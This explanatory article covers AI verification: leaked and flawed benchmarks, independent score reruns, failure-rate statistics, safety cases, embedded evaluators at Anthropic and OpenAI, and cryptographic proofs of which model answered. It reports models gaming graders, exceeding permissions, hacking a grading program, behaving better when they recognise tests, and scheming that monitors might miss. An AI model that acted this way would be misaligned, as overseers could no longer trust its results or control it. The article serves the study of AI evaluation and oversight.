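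The 59.4% figure means that at least 82 of the 500 "verified" tasks were flawed. If no agent could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because flawed tasks tend to be more common among those that models fail.

Some models did pass these tests, which suggested that they had seen the fixes in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a setting with that name. The fixes are public, so developers can easily include them in training data by accident.

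OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the description and the exact fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

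Answers can also leak through the question. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found the solution in the issue's text or comments for 32.67% of successful patches. The paper uses "verification" in yet another sense, for a proposed way to detect memorised answers by having a model solve the same problem several times in separate sessions and measuring how much the solutions differ. The method should work best on long problems, because when a fault has one obvious fix, a model will give identical answers even if it has never seen the problem.

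OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found less leakage, but that also needed repairs. An audit in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 161 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and the cleaned version has 642. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a separate project called SWE-Bench Pro Verified revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

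### Scores that somebody else has rerun

ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks, uses "verified" for scores that, under its published policy, it obtained itself on tasks it keeps private. It started its verification programme in November 2025 because companies were announcing scores obtained with different tasks and prompts, which ARC Prize said made the scores impossible to compare.

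ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. But *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model achieved this score on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and that it scored 70.3% on the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

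The difference is mostly in memory. On the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapted one shows how well a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Scores also depend on reasoning effort. On the standard setup, an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with maximum effort and 17.5% with low effort, but 35.2% with no reasoning.

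"A verified score of 100%" is true but incomplete, like a VIPER brochure that described a correct proof without its assumptions. An independent rerun protects against a company that misreports its results or picks the easiest tasks, but it doesn't change what the benchmark measures. ARC Prize itself wrote that a perfect score would not prove that a model has general intelligence.

Rerunning a test also relies on assumptions. ARC Prize has to send its private tasks to the companies' servers. The companies agree not to keep them, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some could leak over time. It also runs each test only once, so luck may affect the score. AI companies are among its donors, though its policy gives them no say in the testing.

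### Verifier models and verifiable rewards

Machine learning researchers also use "verifier" for a model that grades another model's answers. In 2021, for example, researchers at OpenAI had one model write 100 solutions to each school maths problem it was given. A second model, the verifier, estimated how likely each solution was to be right, and the system submitted the one with the highest estimate.

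This verifier has the same role as the verifier in a proof system, but it isn't sound, because it has only learned from examples what correct solutions tend to look like. Suppose five of the 100 solutions are right, and the verifier accepts all five but also 5% of the wrong ones. It then accepts about five wrong solutions, so about half of the solutions it accepts are wrong, even though it classified 95% of the 100 correctly.

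"Verifier" can also mean a program that runs tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* uses "verifier defect" to mean a fault in the grading setup that determines the score regardless of the agent's solution.

"Verifiable rewards" are used in training. The model attempts many tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code with tests, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. "Verifiable" describes the answers, and training on them does not make the model a verified one.

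The quality of the checker matters more in training than in a benchmark. A small program that checks mathematical proofs will almost never accept a false answer, but a set of tests like SWE-bench's will accept some. In a benchmark this only makes the score too high, but in training the model learns to write code that passes weak tests. Over millions of attempts, training works much like a deliberate search for flaws in the checker. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted.

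| | A "verified" task | A "verified" score | An answer that a verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is claimed? | The issue is clear and the tests are fair | The model got this score | The answer is right |
| Of which object? | A programming task | One model with one setup, on one set of tasks | One answer |
| On what assumptions? | The screeners notice the flaws | The private tasks have stayed private, and the company tests the model that it sells | The checker's standard fits the task |
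| Against what adversary? | None | A developer that wants a higher score | A model whose training rewarded it for getting past checkers |
| With what chance of error? | At least 82 of 500 tasks were flawed | Unknown for a single run | Tiny for a proof checker, usually unknown for tests and grading models |

### What 1,000 trials without a failure can show

Governments most want to know how often a model will do something harmful, and none of these uses of "verification" covers that. Testers can estimate it by running the model many times and counting the failures. They might, for example, run 1,000 independent trials and see no failures.

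If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/1,000</sup> ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

If the failure rate were higher than 0.3%, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of it. The same reasoning applies to the cans of plutonium, except that inspectors start with the size of the violation and work out how many cans to measure.

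A bound of 0.3% still allows about 300,000 failures over 100 million similar uses. The real number could be zero, and the test can't distinguish the two cases. To bring the bound down to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure. Whether 300,000 failures are acceptable depends on the harm each could do, since a bad recipe is a nuisance but even one set of working instructions for a weapon could be a disaster.

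Small tests are much better at revealing large differences than at ruling out low failure rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI ran it without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. A model with a failure rate of 48% would get through 20 trials without a failure about twice in a million attempts, so even a test that short would have shown that the new model behaved differently on these tasks. But 100 trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

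The calculation also requires independent trials. If testers write ten scenarios and run each one 100 times, they have 1,000 results but may have learned about only ten situations. In the worst case, where every repeat of a scenario gives the same outcome, the upper bound is 26%.

### When real use differs from the test

The larger assumption is that the trials resemble real use, as if the testers had drawn them at random from everything people will ask the model to do. Although reasonable for light bulbs from one factory, this assumption is weak for frontier models for at least three reasons.

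The inputs change between testing and use. Suppose the testers left out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, perhaps because it is in a language none of them speaks, and the model fails on half of those requests. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, or 500,000 failures in 100 million uses, even though the test showed none and the calculation was right. Some users also look for failures on purpose, so a fault that affects one input in a million may occur more often than that in use.

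Another reason is that a test may not show everything a model can do. Capability elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance, for example with better prompts, more suitable tools or further training. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on an easier version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the software used with the model.

This has remained true of newer models. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. Within three weeks, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With those settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level on the official setup.

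OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, so it was quick to find the right settings. A developer testing for a dangerous ability has less to gain from a high score, which could delay a release. A model's failure in one setup doesn't prove that it can't do the task, because someone might later find a setup in which it succeeds.

The third reason is that models can often recognise a test. Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common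 for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found in 2025 that models misbehaved less when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. If a model that would misbehave in 1% of real uses behaved the same way in tests, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 1,000 trials would be about 1 in 23,000. If it recognised nine tests out of ten and behaved well in those, the chance would be 37%. If it recognised 99 out of 100, the chance would be 90%.

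Similarly, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until it ended. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it, for example because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

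More trials don't solve any of these problems, because they only reduce random error. Testers can do more by varying the trials, using records of real requests, and looking inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. As Oreskes and colleagues said of scientific models, many varied successes make a claim more likely to be true but don't verify it.

### What testing is good for

Testing has a big advantage over proof because it works on any model of any size. Testers don't need a formula for "harmless" to notice that a model has explained how to make a nerve agent. They also work with the actual model and its software, so they can find faults that a mathematical description would leave out.

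Testing can also prove that a danger exists. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The first half is valuable, though people usually quote the remark as a criticism. As with the ACAS Xu networks, a single genuine failure disproves the claim that a model never fails. A 48% rate of exceeding permission, for example, is good evidence of a problem even if the test was unrealistic in some ways.

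The same goes for abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% shows that the model can solve these puzzles, and the 70.3% score doesn't count against that. Anyone worried about what a model could do should therefore look at the higher score. Positive results can still mislead if the answers have leaked, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, so the tasks have to be new to the model.

Test results can support a claim of safety only as part of an argument, which engineers call a safety case. A British military standard defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, applied the idea to advanced AI and described four kinds of argument: the model is unable to cause a disaster,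 outside controls would stop it, it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it safe.

Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot help an amateur break into a power company's network. Tests might show that the model completes 2% of the necessary steps, and experts might agree that an amateur would need it to complete at least 50%. The developer then has to show that nobody could close the gap with better prompts or tools. GPT-4's score rose tenfold with better software, and the same improvement would bring this model to 20%, still below the threshold. If the model had started at 10%, the improvement would take it past the threshold, and the developer would need a different argument, such as evidence that its safeguards block these requests.

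The benefit is that each test result supports a particular step in the argument, so critics can attack the step that looks weakest. They might say that the experts set the threshold too high, or that the model was deliberately doing badly. Critics have much less to dispute when they see only a benchmark score.

But the quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and check it. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was supposed to have identified the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for over 30 years. An AI developer that writes its own safety case after months of clean test results could easily make the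 same assumption about its model.

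## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

An outsider who can see a developer's internal evidence has a better chance of catching that kind of mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to let outside evaluators in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that AI companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. The other was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

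Amodei wanted every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". After that, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors. Amodei called the access the key step for the "verifiability" of any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

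### Three jobs for one team

Amodei gave the evaluators three jobs, which need different evidence: verifying that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of models and of the training that produces them. A model is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended.

Checking whether a company keeps its commitments is compliance verification. If a company promises to test every new model for sabotage before its own staff can use it, an evaluator can check this by comparing the date of each test with the date staff got access, as long as the records are complete and unaltered. But the evaluator needs a definite rule to check. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking "adequate time" to align and safeguard models, and two honest evaluators could disagree about how long that is.

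Evaluators can report incidents only if they hear about them and are free to tell others. This job is closest to the whistleblower programmes that some people propose for treaties on computing power. If evaluators report nothing, there may have been no incidents, or nobody may have told them.

Assessing alignment is a form of evaluation, with all the weaknesses of tests on AI models, but working inside the company helps. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the OpenAI incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about the company's own precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs the model.

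A company could keep all its commitments and still train a dangerous model, because the commitments might be the wrong ones. So a team that finds the company's records in order has done only part of what Amodei asked for.

### The arrangement that began in October

The first embedded team came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says that the team had started to get employee-like access. METR had already been publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk reports for a year, and one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, finding several new vulnerabilities.

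Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and a place to work at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact information in categories agreed beforehand, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories.

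Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Auditors normally compare records with a standard, whereas evaluators test models. Because the pledge allows either, a company could keep it and still leave out some of Amodei's three jobs.

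Others had already suggested stricter terms. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Robert Trager, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted the redaction process to have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security and intellectual property. They also wanted evaluators to have protection against retaliation, direct contact with the company's board, and no other significant business with the company. It is doubtful whether Accenture meets the last condition, since it and Anthropic set up a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure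 for raising the alarm.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

On 5 November METR published its first large study from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before Anthropic announced the October arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks.

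The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined staff surveys, headcounts and data on the computing power used for training. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

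METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for that last difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, and progress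 on messier work could be slower.

The cause was even harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

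Verifying a promise to slow down would require this kind of measurement, but current measurements are still too imprecise to enforce many limits. Suppose companies agreed not to exceed 1.5 times the old pace. The estimate of 1.9 suggests that Anthropic would be breaking the agreement, but 1.5 is just inside the confidence interval, and the figure of 1.4 suggests that Anthropic would be complying. Inspectors could use this evidence to enforce a limit of five times the old pace, but a limit that loose might not achieve much.

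### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and its report has a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a report on dangerously fast progress shouldn't help competitors go faster. Removing those details also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration influenced a particular redaction.

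Readers can compare the scores of released models for themselves and see how far METR's estimate moves when the method changes. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace. Adding the recent internal models, whose scores readers have to take on trust, raised an earlier published estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation untenable. He adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have only METR's word that it found none.

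They also have to trust Anthropic, because METR worked from the company's data. An evaluator can look for contradictions between the data, the interviews and the staff surveys, but what it sees may be accurate and still incomplete, which was also the difficulty for nuclear inspectors in Iraq. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid data from METR, but a company that wanted to would have the opportunity under the same arrangement.

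Even full publication would not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they could not see it because of the redactions.

Redactions had caused much less trouble earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No redacted information was important to its conclusions, except in places that the report marks. The November study needed details about how Anthropic trains its models, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. Deeper access may therefore produce better-informed conclusions that outsiders are less able to check.

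METR could reduce this problem by publishing hashes of the redacted evidence now, so that if Anthropic releases the evidence in a few years, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed. Mowshowitz wants Congress to look at the full report and supports a call to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the secret parts without publishing them.

### A public claim and a private one

The same access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor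 of 2 overall".

METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, which no test of a model could have revealed.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later wrote that, on her reading, they had crossed it. When a threshold depends on such an uncertain measurement, a company has a lot of room to decide when it applies.

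### Verifying claims or producing evidence

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them and report publicly. This resembles auditing in other industries, and would let critics see which claim an evaluator had examined. Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that Apollo thinks developers must be able to make with confidence. "Subversion" here means trying to undermine the measures that keep a model, or its successors, aligned and under control.

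| Claim | What would refute it | What confirming it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion | Training tasks in which subversion earned a higher reward | Examining all the training tasks, including ones that reward it by accident |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion | A good test in which the model attempts it | Checking that the tests were strong and that their results do suggest this |
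| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | One attempt | Complete records, and a way to recognise every attempt in them |
| People or monitors would detect subversive reasoning | One example that they miss | Evidence about reasoning that the model might be hiding |

The claim about evaluations is the easiest to confirm because it concerns what the evidence suggests, not what the model will do. It could be true even of a model that recognised the tests and behaved well in them. The claim about internal use is much stronger. If there was a single attempt and evaluators read a random tenth of the records, they would have a 90% chance of missing it. Software could screen all the records, but this would help only if it could recognise an attempt, so the claim about internal use depends on the one about detecting subversive reasoning. In practice, evaluators will be much better at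 falsifying these claims than at verifying them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay giving her personal views, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute cleanly and there is no settled method for measuring the risk. She would rather have evaluators investigate important questions as scientists do, and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could disagree with its judgement and tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one.

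Cotra is right that most current claims are too vague, and Apollo's list partly addresses this. We can learn something when a precise claim turns out to be wrong. But companies might also choose claims they know will pass, and checking a list of claims won't uncover dangers that nobody put on it. An open investigation is more likely to find those. The assessment that METR published six weeks later fell well short of Cotra's own standard, because readers could not see most of the evidence behind its judgements.

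OpenAI is trying out Apollo Research's approach. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced on 16 November that six evaluators would work inside OpenAI for four months, examining one area for each of the four claims. OpenAI has agreed that the evaluators may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. METR may similarly disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. If METR had not had that right, readers of the November assessment might have assumed they were seeing the main evidence.

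### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers with a flat "No", arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small to watch it, and there only as long as Anthropic allows. The essay appeared in September, before the October arrangement and the November report.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. METR also has indirect financial ties to Anthropic through the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which has funders who invest in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR grew, as well as a RAND programme that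 later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

METR's policies address some of this. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It has a policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any it can't remove. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If that total included the RAND money, the RAND money was about a seventh of it. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

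But METR does accept free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. Gyges objects that these are worth a lot of money. For the November assessment, Anthropic supplied tokens that METR used mostly to analyse data. If METR used them on Claude, it was examining Anthropic's data with Anthropic's own tool. Nuclear inspectors who borrowed a plant's scales would want to check them first. METR could repeat a sample of the analysis with another company's model, though Anthropic might object to sending the data to a competitor.

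METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its policies are. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that the evidence did not support this conclusion and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests. In November it again agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk while criticising the report. A friendly evaluator might do the same, but so might a strict one if the risk really was low. METR's independence will face a harder test when it thinks that a model is too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagrees.

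A policy on donations does not address the social ties. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. The review would cost little and give readers more to rely on than METR's assessment of itself.

Gyges is also right that a nonprofit with about 35 employees cannot watch a company with thousands. But six people can check whether Anthropic follows a rule if they can choose records at random from a complete list. As with AI chips, a sample of 230 gives a 90% chance of catching a violation that affects 1% of the records. Random sampling is much less useful for finding a single serious incident or judging whether a new training method is safe. Those jobs need more people with more expertise.

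### The comparison with bank supervisors

Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei's comparison with banks is weakest here, because METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything. American bank supervisors can demand a bank's records, and lying to them is a crime. Their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice and remove its executives. (Gyges writes that regulators will send bank employees to prison, but that takes a prosecutor and a court.) If Anthropic removed METR, the public would notice and probably suspect the worst, which gives the company a reason not to. It is less clear that anyone would notice if METR softened a report to stay.

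The funding of outside evaluators differs less from that of bank supervisors than one might expect. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets nearly all its income from fees those banks pay. But a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a report, whereas Anthropic could stop supplying evaluators with tokens.

Bank supervisors are also much more secretive than METR. Their examination reports are confidential by law. This secrecy is tolerable because supervisors can act on what they find without convincing the public. METR's only real power is to publish, so each redaction reduces that power.

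Supervisors don't always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix its problems. But the supervisors could enter the bank, see its records and demand changes without its permission. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would answer Gyges's objection that Anthropic can revoke the evaluators' access, and legal limits on redaction would give the company less control over what METR's readers see.

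## FlashProve: a cryptographic proof of which model answered

An evaluator who has tested a model inside Anthropic can't tell from outside whether customers are getting that model. Customers can't tell either, because they receive only text. A reseller might send their requests to a cheaper model, or an intruder on the server might alter the replies. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways for a provider to save money, such as rounding the weights more coarsely than advertised, skipping layers, dropping the start of a long conversation, or reusing the answer to a similar question. Reading the replies is a poor way to catch any of this, since cheap models also answer most questions well.

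In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that its staff built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It lets a provider prove that an output came from particular weights without revealing those weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes such proofs as useful to customers and security teams, and as possibly helpful in "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

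### How the proof works

A provider would use FlashProve in four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. It runs the model and sends the reply.
3. Afterwards it goes through the computation again in a special form and produces a proof that the committed weights give that output.
4. The user checks the proof on an ordinary computer, using the commitment but not the weights.

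A commitment has to be binding, so that the provider can't switch to other weights later, and hiding, so that nobody can work out the weights from it. Hashes make it binding, because nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash, but they don't always hide the contents. If a bidder publishes the hash of a bid between £1 and £100, a rival can hash all hundred possible bids to find the match. The bidder can prevent this by adding a long random string to the bid before hashing it.

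The proof has to cover trillions of multiplications, so a user who checked a few at random would almost certainly miss a single wrong one. FlashProve therefore encodes the provider's record of the computation so that any error affects nearly all of the encoded version. The encoding, called a Reed–Solomon code, uses a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and records the polynomial's values at many points. Suppose the correct list is 3, 1, 5 and the provider's list is 3, 1, 4. The polynomials are 3 + *x* + 5*x*<sup>2</sup> and 3 + *x* + 4*x*<sup>2</sup>. At *x* = 2 they give 25 and 21, and they agree only at *x* = 0.

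The polynomials for two different lists of a million numbers can agree at no more than 999,999 values of *x*, and FlashProve's arithmetic allows about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> values. Comparing the polynomials at one random value therefore has at most about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of missing the difference. Checking one random entry in the lists instead would miss a single wrong number 999,999 times out of a million. The full protocol uses related tests to check that each step of the computation follows from the steps before it, and that the weights match the commitment.

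In the test with two coloured balls, the man has to toss a coin out of his friend's sight, but a FlashProve user doesn't have to toss anything. The random values come from hashing what the provider has already committed to, so the provider can't choose them freely, and anyone can check the proof later. But the provider can make small changes in private and keep trying until a false proof passes, so the error probability has to be extremely small. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper about a competing system, gives that system an error probability of 2<sup>−103</sup> per attempt. After 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, more than anyone is likely to make, the provider's chance of success would still be at most 2<sup>−39</sup>, or about 1 in 550 billion.

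This is cryptographic soundness. It holds against a cheat with limited computing power, as long as nobody finds a serious flaw in the hash function.

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. The man with the balls, for example, learns that their colours differ but not which one is red. FlashProve gets this property by mixing random numbers into the data the user sees. Sable lacks it. Each proof reveals a few values computed from the weights, and Solberg estimates that after about 19,000 proofs anyone could reconstruct the whole model. That doesn't matter for models whose weights are already public, but it rules out Sable in its present form for a company like Anthropic.

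### Speed, size and cost

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters (about 17 billion) for each token, so the prover only has to do work for those. The only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

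| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model reported | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen models of about 32 billion |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one chip | About 110 tokens a second, in batches of 24 requests | About 44 tokens a second, for one text of 4,096 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one core |
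| Computing cost compared with running the model | 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, while Solberg compared Sable with its own serving engine. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that FlashProve is also much slower on single requests, at about 17 tokens a second.

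The commitment takes 39 minutes to make and lasts for about 16 million requests. A popular service could use those up quickly, and it would then need a new commitment and a way to show that the weights inside hadn't changed.

### One proof, one token

Solberg explains that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one that the model would rank first after a given text. The speed of 110 tokens a second includes all the text that the system processes, most of which it doesn't check as output. A batch of 24 requests takes about 221 seconds, so the default setting checks one new token roughly every nine seconds. Checking a 500-token reply this way would take 500 proofs, totalling more than 9 GB.

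FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but its standard is looser than requiring each token to be the model's first choice. News reports that each reply comes with a proof are therefore true of the whole reply only under this setting.

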